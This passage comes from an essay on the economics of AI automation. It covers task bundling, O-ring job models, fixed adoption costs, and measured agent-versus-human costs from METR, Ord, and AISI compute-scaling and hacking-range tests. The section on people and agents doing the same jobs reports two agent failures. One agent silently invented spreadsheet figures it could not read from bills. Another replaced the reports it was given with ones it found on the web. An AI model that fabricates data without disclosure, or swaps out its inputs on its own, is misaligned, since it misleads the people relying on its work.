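Over longer periods, firms can change which tasks make up each job. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), smooth technical change alters the content of jobs gradually, but the number of jobs changes through discrete reorganisations. The way a firm bundles tasks can also preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task.

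### When every task has to go well

In some jobs, doing one task badly makes the others less valuable. If a lawyer misreads the client's aims, a well-formatted contract is of little use. Economists call these O-ring jobs, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and model them by multiplying the quality of each task instead of adding it. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better.

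Suppose a job has four equal tasks, output is the product of their qualities, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. If each quality starts at 1, output is also 1. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has a third more time for each of the others, and their combined contribution rises to (4/3)³, or 2.37. Output therefore doesn't fall as long as the machine achieves at least 42% of the worker's original quality. The machine needs to reach 59% to be worth using on a second task as well, and 100% for a third. For the last task, it would have to be four times as good as the worker originally was, because the worker would by then be spending the whole day on that task.

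So an O-ring job can be very hard to automate fully even when its first tasks are easy to automate. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the worker's pay may rise as more of the job is automated, because each hour of human work then multiplies more machine work. Workers are probably less protected from full automation than in this example, because few people do a task four times as well when they have four times as long.

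It also depends on customers being willing to pay for better work. If they aren't, the firm keeps the original quality and cuts hours. If machines are nearly free, the worker's hours in the four-task job fall to 49% of the original when machine quality reaches 80%, and to 34% at 90%. They approach 25% just before the machine matches the worker, then drop to zero. A lawyer in this position would see their hours shrink for several years before the work suddenly ended.

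Multiplication can also lead a firm to automate several tasks at once. Suppose the four-task job produces $100 of value an hour, machines do each task as well as the worker, and using one costs $145 an hour for each task. One machine raises output to $237 an hour, a gain of $137, which doesn't cover its cost. Two machines raise output to $400, a gain of $300, and cost $290. The firm will therefore automate two tasks or none. If machine quality had been rising slowly, the firm would have bought no machines at 98% of the worker's quality and two at 99%.

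Those machines cost more than the job originally produced. At $3 an hour, the firm automates tasks one at a time rather than in lumps, as quality passes roughly 42%, 59% and 100%. Cheap inference therefore makes O-ring jobs change more gradually, the opposite of what the argument for sudden automation requires. The firm would again automate in lumps if it had to spend a lot on each task in other ways, such as connecting software, retraining staff or satisfying a regulator.

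Imas asks what a firm would gain from spending $10 million to automate one task. The firm gains little if the job has nineteen other tasks that still need a person, but it can save the whole wage if this is the only task left. Suppose the firm pays 100 people $100,000 each a year. Automating the last task pays for itself in a year, while automating one task out of twenty saves at most $500,000 a year and takes at least twenty years to pay off. A reader of Imas's article concluded that such jobs would disappear with "extreme abruptness", because firms would wait until others had automated the first nineteen tasks and then pay to automate the twentieth.

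That prediction fits general AI models quite well, since their developers improve them at many tasks without waiting for a particular employer to invest. It also implies that the workers most at risk are those with few distinct tasks. Imas worries more about lorry drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, whose jobs combine seven or eight kinds of work. The consultants look more at risk by the usual measures of exposure to AI, which count the share of tasks a language model could speed up.

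Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, is less sure how workers fare just before their job is fully automated. Better AI makes the remaining human task more valuable, but it also gives the employer a better alternative to paying a worker to do it. Once full automation looks credible, pay could rise or fall, so rising wages are not a reliable sign that a job is safe.

### Fixed costs and minimum scale

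A firm that must build or adapt an AI system before using it needs enough work to spread the cost over. In a 2024 study, *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues measured how much this mattered for computer vision, software that interprets images. They found 414 tasks in a US government database that such software could do, asked people who do those tasks how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of building one. *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the work for the Brookings think tank, reports that 36% of American jobs outside farming had at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% had one that was worth automating.

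That summary and Stackpole's *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* both use a small bakery to explain the gap. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients are good. If five bakers each earn $48,000 a year, automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system cost.

Suppose a system costs $100,000 a year. Each baker's checks cost $2,880 a year, so the system pays for itself in a bakery with 35 or more bakers, which is its minimum viable scale. If the price halves every two years, the system pays for itself in a bakery with 18 bakers after two years, but a bakery with five has to wait more than five and a half. The software could do the task on the first day, but adoption is gradual because bakeries differ in size.

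Brookings finds that the system cost a vision task can justify varies widely across the economy. Some tasks could justify a $100 million system, while others would not be worth automating even for $1,000. Because of this range, costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

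Brookings derives two phases from this. In the first, a burst, firms automate the tasks that are already worth automating. After that, further automation depends on lower costs or new ways of selling AI, and across a wide range of assumptions it destroys fewer jobs each year than the economy ordinarily does. Stackpole adds that some AI automation would replace older kinds of automation, so its job losses can't simply be added to the ordinary ones. The burst could still be large, since the vision tasks already worth automating accounted for about 23% of the pay for all vision tasks. The calculation doesn't estimate how quickly firms would act.

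These results are for an older kind of AI. In 2026 some of the same researchers extended the work in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, the study that found partial automation is often cheapest. They surveyed 3,778 workers and experts and modeled firms that could choose how much of a task to automate. For firms that build their own systems, it was worth automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, and most of the saving came from automating only part of a task. The drop from 23% to 11% comes from the change in method rather than from any change in the technology.

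### AI sold as a service

Computer-vision systems were expensive for small firms mainly because each firm needed its own. Brookings estimates that if suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, AI would be cheaper than people for as much as 88% of the pay for vision tasks, compared with 23% when each firm has its own system. A change in how companies sell AI could make most of this work worth automating within a few years, including in the five-person bakery, even if the systems gained no new abilities.

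Developers already sell language-model agents this way, so a firm can buy a single $3 attempt. This removes the cost that mattered most in the vision studies, but some fixed costs remain. Brookings argues that even ready-made models need adapting to each user. Someone has to give the agent access to the firm's records, write down how the firm does things, test the results and decide who checks them.

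How much the set-up cost slows adoption depends on its size and on how often the firm does the task. In the earlier example, an agent that succeeded 80% of the time did a $100 task for an average of $43, including a $20 check and the cost of having a person redo the failures. That saves $57 per task, so a firm that spends $10,000 on set-up needs to do the task about 175 times to recover the money. This takes about six months if the firm does the task every day, and more than three years if it does it once a week. If set-up costs $1,000, the weekly user breaks even in about four months.

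Much of that set-up is programming, which agents do best, so its cost may fall quickly. If it does, adoption dates will be less spread out than in the vision studies, with large and small firms taking up a new ability at closer to the same time. The cost of training people, changing contracts or persuading a regulator will probably fall more slowly.

A general agent also reduces how often a firm has to pay set-up costs, because much of the set-up serves many tasks. The slow second phase in the Brookings model depends on each task needing a separate system, with its own data and minimum scale. A firm that has connected an agent to its accounts to match invoices, however, has already paid for most of what it needs to chase late payments. When a better model comes out, the firm can often switch to it within days. Fixed costs may therefore delay a firm's first automated task by years but barely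 delay its tenth.

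## Measured costs of AI and human work

The examples so far have used a $3 attempt at a $100 task. That is about right for software, although most of the evidence comes from successful runs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a Google L4 engineer divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the AI agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as the expert would have.

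Kwa and colleagues took this to mean that developers could spend much more on inference and still undercut the expert. It is less clear that the extra spending would help. Every model they studied did better with a larger token budget, but most levelled off far below the limit, as we would expect if AI does a task either cheaply or not at all.

David Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a rough figure for later models in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025. METR was then limiting runs to about 8 million tokens of text. On the longer tasks, using that many tokens cost at most a tenth as much as paying a person with the right expertise. Rein didn't expect this to last, and thought very long tasks would become expensive as models got better at using extra computing power.

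The ratio also depends on which person the agent replaces. Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took to fix some real issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At $143.61 an hour, that is $12 for the maintainer and $194 for the contractor, so an agent that costs 3% as much as the contractor costs nearly half as much as the maintainer. METR's task times also come from people new to the code, so its cost ratios make agents look cheaper than they would be relative to a firm's own staff who know the code.

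The maintainers also needed 3.5 minutes on average to judge an agent's solution. On a 5-minute repair, even a free agent would have to be right 70% of the time before it saved them any work. On a 20-minute repair, 18% would be enough. (Easy issues were quicker to judge than the average, so 70% is probably a little high.)

### Ord's hourly rates

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) estimates the cost of having an AI agent do an hour of human work. He divided the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. For example, if an agent with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, its rate is $10 an hour.

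He used a chart from METR's GPT-5 results that shows how far each model's horizon extends as the budget per task rises. He couldn't get the answer from METR's total spending, because its testers keep going until scores have clearly levelled off and sometimes spend many times more than necessary. On each of the chart's curves, he marked the point where the hourly rate is lowest, which he called the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

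At the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. A human engineer cost $120 an hour. The agents' hourly costs rose steeply as they approached their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the point where its performance finally levelled off, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its cost per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, or about 25 times as much for tasks less than three times as long.

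Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. If that is right, using an agent would cost more than hiring a person when agents first became able to do a task, so the cheap-or-impossible claim would be false at the point that matters most for sudden automation.

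He acknowledged that the analysis covered few models, that the correlation was weak, and that he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older o1, and he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. The two rates at or above the human price are both for those newer models. If those estimates were three times too high, o3 would cost about $117 an hour and GPT-5 about $40.

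### What the individual runs cost

A reply to Ord from the first half of 2026 estimated the price of individual runs in METR's records from their token counts. Among successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the median run for current leading models cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this ratio hadn't risen from one model to the next.

The two methods produce very different cost estimates for the same model. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but by Ord's method GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. The estimates differ because Ord's budget is a spending limit for every task, while the horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths.

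Suppose an agent solves two-hour tasks for $2 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $20 each. With a limit of $5 per task, the eight-hour successes count as failures, and the fitted curve might give a horizon of one hour. Raising the limit to $20 counts them as successes and might move the horizon to two hours. Dividing the new limit by the new horizon gives $10 an hour, which is more than the agent cost on either kind of task: $1 an hour for the two-hour tasks and $2.50 an hour for the eight-hour tasks.

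This is roughly what happened with GPT-5. Expensive successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours accounted for most of the growth in its horizon from about two hours to three and a half. By the reply's estimate, Ord's method overstates typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies so much between models could also create or hide a trend.

The author then asked how fast the horizon grows if a firm will pay no more than a fixed fraction of the human price. With limits from 1/4 to 1/32 of that price, the horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. This shows that the delay between the headline result and affordable work isn't growing, though there may still be a delay. If a spending limit cut every model's horizon to a quarter, affordable work would be two doublings behind, or about six months. Tighter limits shortened Claude Opus 4's horizon only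 modestly, so the real delay is probably shorter.

The reply also has weaknesses, which its author acknowledged. METR's records don't separate the tokens a model reads from the more expensive ones it writes, and the software around the models varied. Including failed runs raised the ratio for o3 and its predecessors, whose failed runs were expensive, but made little difference for most other models. The author also accepted that the first AI systems with human-level intelligence might cost more than people.

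The reply is more convincing about what a firm pays when an agent succeeds, because it uses the cost of actual runs. Bills can rise without changing the ratio of AI to human costs, because agents take on longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but it illustrates the point with invented data.

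A different objection, from Epoch AI, is that all the models Ord compared were state of the art when they came out, so his data can't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards, for example when a smaller model learns from a larger one's reasoning. This is a good reason to doubt that high costs would last, but it doesn't support the argument for sudden automation. If AI can do a task at $350 an hour and the cost later falls below $120, the task went through the expensive phase that is supposed to be rare, and the people who do it could have watched the price fall.

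### Expensive successes and unpaid failures

Researchers can measure what an AI agent costs on a task only if an agent has done the task. This selection can make the evidence that AI does tasks either cheaply or not at all look stronger than it is.

Suppose a hundred tasks each cost $100 when a person does them. An agent can do fifty of them for $3 each and another twenty for $200 each, but the tester stops every run at $10. The results will show fifty cheap successes, no expensive ones, and fifty failures, even though the agent could have done twenty of the failed tasks at twice the human price. The token limit Rein described has the same effect. If using all 8 million tokens costs less than a tenth of a person's pay, every successful run will also cost less than a tenth.

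Kwa and colleagues found that most models' success rates levelled off as spending approached the limit, which is the best evidence that METR isn't missing many such tasks. If many tasks became possible just above the limit, success rates should still have been climbing. This is much weaker evidence about budgets a hundred times larger. GPT-5 may be an exception, since Ord notes that METR originally published its cost chart to show that the model might not have reached its plateau.

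Failed runs cost money too. Suppose a firm gives GPT-5 tasks of about an hour and a half, stops each attempt at $10, and loses the whole $10 on every failure. At a success rate of 50%, it pays for one failure with each $1.29 success, or $11.29 in total. That is 6% of the $180 a person would charge at Ord's rate. At a success rate of 10%, it pays for nine failures, and the total rises to about $91, or half the human price. The success rate would have to fall to about 5% before the agent cost more than the person. Leaving out failures therefore changes the 3% figure a good deal, but doesn't by itself make agents expensive. (None of this includes checking.)

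Agents may also succeed mainly on the easier tasks of any given length, which are probably cheaper as well. In the data used for the reply to Ord, the ratio of AI cost to human cost was lower for successful runs on longer tasks than on shorter ones, and its author thought this was the likely reason. This selection effect should be weaker at the 80% horizon, where agents solve most of the tasks. AI costs there were still well below human costs, although o1 was noticeably more expensive than the other models.

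Selection also affects the human figures. METR bases its human times on successful attempts, but in its two sets of longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. An employer would also pay for the time spent on failed attempts. If failures took as long as successes, each human success would cost almost twice as much, and the agents' cost ratios would be about half as large. The true correction is probably smaller, because METR's payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early.

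### People and agents on the same jobs

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, avoided one of these problems by averaging costs over all the tasks, including those the agents got wrong. They gave each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design to three freelancers and four AI agents. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 a task with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or 4% and 10% of the human price.

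The agents' success rates, however, were 32.5–49.5% lower than the freelancers'. If the Claude version succeeded at 40% of its tasks, for example, each success would cost about $6. The firm could then spend up to $7.50 checking each attempt before a freelancer became cheaper.

Some of the failures would be hard to catch for $7.50. One agent couldn't read the numbers in images of bills, so it put plausible ones in a spreadsheet without saying it had made them up. To notice this, a reviewer would have to compare the spreadsheet with the bills, which is most of the original job. In another case, an agent had trouble with the company reports it was given and searched the web for replacements.

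The freelancers could use AI themselves. Those who used it for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed it whole tasks worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. The slowdown figure comes from only about three workers, who Wang and colleagues suggest may have been less skilled. Still, it illustrates how a job can become more expensive even when AI does the task for a few dollars of inference.

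In one data-analysis task an agent got stuck looking for its files. After a person had found them, it completed the analysis, and together they were 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The agent had failed the task as set, but could do most of it cheaply. (These are 2025 agents, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.)

### Ahead at small budgets, behind at large ones

In METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent started out cheaper than a person and became more expensive on the same problem. METR spent up to $10,000 on each agent over five days. With human work at $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, Claude Opus 4.8 gained more than a person would have on any budget up to about $3,300. By the end of its run it had gained roughly 1.5%, which a person would have achieved for $3,750. If each run used the full $10,000, Opus 4.8 cost 2.7 times as much as a person would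 have for the same gain, and GPT-5.5, which gained about 1%, cost four times as much.

Neither agent simply hit a wall. The newer models kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget bought only about the same gain as the one before. Whether a firm should call this cheap or expensive depends a great deal on what people would charge, as the expenditure horizons show:

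| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's estimate of the human cost is probably too low. One contributor to the contest estimated that he had spent 500 hours in a year thinking and chatting about ideas, and METR didn't count that time. Averaged over his 18 records, it comes to 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that contributors reported spending directly on each record METR asked about. Including this time would roughly double the human cost and make the agents compare more favorably.

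However, the contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of the agents' changes, which made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others as brittle, such as a trick that froze part of the model just before it reached the target score.

The agents also relied much more on computing power than people did. The two contributors METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had used about $3,000–4,000 of computer time in total. Experiments made up most of the cost of an agent run, so a single $10,000 run could use as much computer time as both contributors together. One contributor said the bottleneck had been ideas, not computing power, whereas GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. METR thinks its own set-up was wasteful. But if experiments were 80% of the cost of Opus 4.8's run and better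 software had halved that part, the run would still have cost $6,000, or 1.6 times the human price.

### Which tasks lie in the middle

In most of these cases, the agent's own reading and writing is cheap. When a task is possible but expensive, the expense usually comes from experiments, as in the speedrun, or from people's time spent checking, as with the bills and the five-minute repair. OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from professional work, accounts for checking by adding the cost of expert review and rework to the model's cost. A new model can reduce the cost of experiments and checking if it needs fewer experiments or makes fewer mistakes, but cheaper tokens alone do little.

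Inference can become expensive when an agent keeps searching for a solution. Redwood Research expects this mainly where answers are easy to check, such as making software faster or writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them. Another example is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which o3 improved greatly with very large budgets. Redwood Research suggests that in such areas an agent might need eight times the computing power to double the length of task it can do.

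Suppose the agent starts at 3% of the human price. Each doubling in task length then multiplies the agent's cost by eight and the person's by two, so the agent's cost rises from 3% of the person's to 12%, 48% and then 192%. The agent costs as much as a person on tasks about six times as long as the first ones, and ten times as much on tasks about eighteen times as long. Firms would normally leave the wide range of tasks between those lengths to people, even though agents can do them.

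Each task might not stay in that range for long. If the horizon at any given cost ratio doubles every 3.6 months, a task that AI does at ten times the human price today will fall to the human price in about six months. The people who do that task would get one or two model generations of notice, but only if somebody has paid for the expensive run that shows an agent can do it.

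## Experiments that vary the computing budget

Finding out whether a new model makes a task possible or only cheaper requires running old and new models on the same tasks and spending far more than testers usually do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, did this on a large scale in 2026.

### Up to a thousand times the usual budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven tests, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the published defaults. The main comparison covered five tests and three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model made ten separate runs at every task, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five with only an acknowledgement of each answer. A model could submit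 up to 999 answers in a run.

The usual budgets in the table are the highest that testers commonly allow, and the gains are averages across the six models.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
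| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench is the clearest case in which a larger budget didn't help. All six models levelled off within the usual budget, and 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. Gains on the two software tests were also small, but because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%.

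The other two tests were about hacking. McFadyen and colleagues took those results from earlier AISI work, which used a partly different set of models. On 71 short exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

A larger budget did not reliably let older models catch up with newer ones. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while their successors generally kept improving. The experiment used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so one or two of them could change this result. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular also found that newer models kept gaining as budgets grew, while older ones gained less.

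### New tasks or cheaper ones

McFadyen and colleagues also asked what newer models do better. They measured a model's reach as the share of tasks it solved in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success did not count. For those tasks, they measured how reliably the model solved them and how many tokens it generated.

Newer models had greater reach on all six tests in this analysis, and they were more reliable on every one except HealthBench. Their efficiency improved less consistently, since they needed fewer tokens on four of the tests but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

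The gains in reach suggest that new models do more than complete the same tasks with less computing. However, reach includes only what a model did within the experiment's largest budget. Opus 4 might have solved a problem with a billion tokens that it failed to solve with 10 million.

The way failed runs ended suggests that a larger budget would rarely have helped on some tests. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsolved runs stopped with tokens left over because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsolved runs used up the budget, so the models probably would have solved some of those tasks with a larger one.

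The experiment's software ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row, which may have stopped a few models before they reached a different answer. Starting again can also produce a different answer. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest budget among ten separate runs, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by only 3 points. The newest models generally gained least from separate runs, and three of them did slightly worse on FrontierMath because each run had only a tenth of the tokens.

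Ten answers are useful only if somebody can tell which is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it wasn't. The 25-point gain depends on an answer key, which nobody has for a question they need answered. Programmers are in a better position because automated tests can do much the same job as the key.

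The gains in reliability also complicate the idea of a flip. If one model solves a task in two runs out of five and its successor solves it in all five, AI could do the task before it could do it reliably. And AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Much more expensive, and still cheap

An agent may still cost far less than a person even when spending on it rises fiftyfold. In AISI's hacking tests with Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as impossible, even though agents could do them cheaply.

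AISI has also calculated time horizons for hacking tasks at different budgets, using an 80% success rate. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the current leading models, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

An older model caught up by spending more. Its 4-hour horizon with the large budget was longer than the newer models' 2-hour horizon with the small one. At the $143.61 an hour that METR used for an expert, a task that takes a person three hours costs about $430. The older model could probably do it for between $10 and $60, and the newer one for less. The price fell a long way between the two models, but the agent was never more expensive than the person in this example.

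High-budget tests can therefore give early warning. AISI had estimated from small-budget tests that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that pace, they would take about 13 months to rise from 2 hours to 14, but the larger budget raised them to 14 hours immediately.

In these figures, multiplying the agent's budget by twenty made its horizon about seven times as long. A person costs seven times as much on tasks that long, so the agent's cost relative to a person's roughly triples. With each twentyfold increase in budget, an agent that starts at 3% of a person's cost would go to about 9%, then 24%, then 70%, by which point its tasks would be 343 times as long. Under the much steeper costs that Redwood Research supposed, it would cost as much as a person on tasks only about six times as long.

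Nobody has measured that exchange rate over anything like three steps, and it would surely be worse on tests where models level off early. A separate result also gives little sign that long tasks are becoming uneconomic. AISI took 289 software and hacking tasks that agents had solved and compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for each with the time a person would take. Tasks that would take a person ten times as long took roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The comparison counts only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, so it leaves out the tokens spent on failed attempts.

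The largest budget AISI mentions comes from Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks. A billion tokens would cost $1,200 at the highest price in the hacking tests, while one week of an engineer's time costs about $5,700 at METR's rate.

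### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built as its hardest test of hacking ability. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt to break into the network. The later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

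OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the second week of November. The success rate on the network therefore rose from zero to 100% within about four months, although AISI had expected the network to remain difficult for much longer.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems and no real users. These differences limit what the result implies for real companies, but they matter less for comparing the models, provided all three worked under the same conditions.

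The successes were cheap from the start. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, an easier simulated network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, or nearly $2,900 of work at METR's rate. If Zero Energy would take an expert at least as long, GPT-6 Astra completed it for at most 15% of the human cost and GPT-6.2 Astra for at most 6%.

The weak point in this evidence for a flip is GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. According to Thesis9, AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even so, there was an expensive phase in the full sense only if Sol would have needed more than $2,900, about seven times what GPT-6 Astra typically spent. If Sol could have done the task for $1,000, the task was already cheap in July and the test didn't show it.

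Other tests gave some indication that this would happen. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol was also close to GPT-6 Astra on many separate skills. Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The two were nearly equal on evading detection, at 51% and 52%.

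Small differences of this kind can produce a large one over a long task. Suppose a task has thirty steps and a failure at any of them ends it. An agent that gets each step right 85% of the time finishes less than 1% of its attempts. At 94% it finishes 16%, and at 99% it finishes 74%. Real agents can often recover from a failed step, so these numbers only illustrate how a steady gain in skill can look like a sudden jump when a test counts only complete success. Measuring the separate skills would have shown more of the change in advance.

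In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack the fully hardened targets, so success on Zero Energy does not mean that every network has become easy to attack.

### The price of a puzzle

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows about three examples of a coloured grid before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 first reached high scores on the original version, ARC-AGI-1, in December 2024, by spending a great deal on each puzzle.

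The price of good scores then fell quickly. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, compare their own system with earlier ones. An early system by Greenblatt wrote large numbers of candidate programs and cost around $400 a puzzle. Later systems by Berman and by Pang searched for solutions more economically. Dividing each system's cost by its score gives the cost of a solved puzzle:

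| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, 2024 | 53.6% | $29 | $54 |
| Berman, 2025 | 79.6% | $8.42 | $10.60 |
| Pang | 77.1% | $2.56 | $3.30 |
| Moghe and Chin, 2026 | 67.3% | $0.62 | $0.92 |

Suppose a person earns $30 an hour and takes ten minutes to solve a puzzle, so that a solution costs $5. Berman's 2024 system cost about eleven times that amount, and his 2025 system about twice that amount. Pang's system cost two-thirds of the $5, and Moghe and Chin's less than a fifth. On these assumptions, AI could solve many of the puzzles at least a year before it was worth using, and anyone who followed the prices could see the change coming.

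The comparison is rough because Moghe and Chin used the 400 public puzzles, which may have leaked into their model's training data, while official scores come from puzzles the organisers hold back. The systems also solved different shares of the puzzles, and the last few to be solved are probably the hardest. The falling price applies only to ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles in the same format, so a system that solves the old ones for a dollar may fail on the new ones or need far more computing power.

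Part of the fall came from better software around the model. Moghe and Chin used the openly available model DeepSeek V3.2 throughout their main experiments. It solved 15.5% of the puzzles when it answered each in a single attempt. It solved 57.5%, at $0.25 a puzzle, when several copies first looked for the rule and another copy then turned their suggestions into a program. Letting that last copy ask for new suggestions whenever its program failed raised the score to 67.3%. So a puzzle the model couldn't solve could become cheap to solve without a new model, which counts against the second step of the argument for sudden automation.

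The puzzles suit this method because a program that turns the example grids into the right results is probably correct. Choosing programs by this test achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice would have. Extra attempts at writing the program soon stopped helping, but a wider range of guesses about the rule helped most. Similarly, the models in AISI's experiment failed because they lacked a new idea.

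### Where people are cheap

A task therefore goes through an expensive phase only if answers are easy to check and new attempts differ from the old ones. Both are true of ARC-AGI-1 and of some mathematics in which a computer can check the result. In HealthBench's medical conversations, longer runs didn't help. Ten fresh attempts often included a better answer, but someone with medical knowledge would have to pick it out. On SWE-Bench Pro, tests make checking easy, but models tended to settle on one answer and repeat it. Older models had little to gain from a bigger budget on either benchmark, so improvement was more likely to come from a new model.

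Hacking also meets both conditions, and larger budgets clearly help there, but the agents in these experiments remained much cheaper than people. The difference from ARC-AGI-1 is largely in the cost of human labor. An agent that spends $29 on a puzzle is expensive because a person can solve it in minutes, while one that spends $429 breaking into a network is cheap because an expert might need days. An expensive phase is most likely when a person can do quickly what an agent can do only by searching through many possibilities. When a task takes a highly paid specialist a long time, an agent can be much more wasteful and still cost less than the specialist when it first succeeds.

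## Experiments on sudden abilities in larger models

In AISI's experiments, a bigger budget didn't reliably let an old model match a new one, so many tasks probably become feasible only when a new model arrives. That could still happen gradually, with each model doing a little better than the last. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether abilities improve gradually or appear suddenly, mostly by comparing models of different sizes.

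### Jumps in early language models

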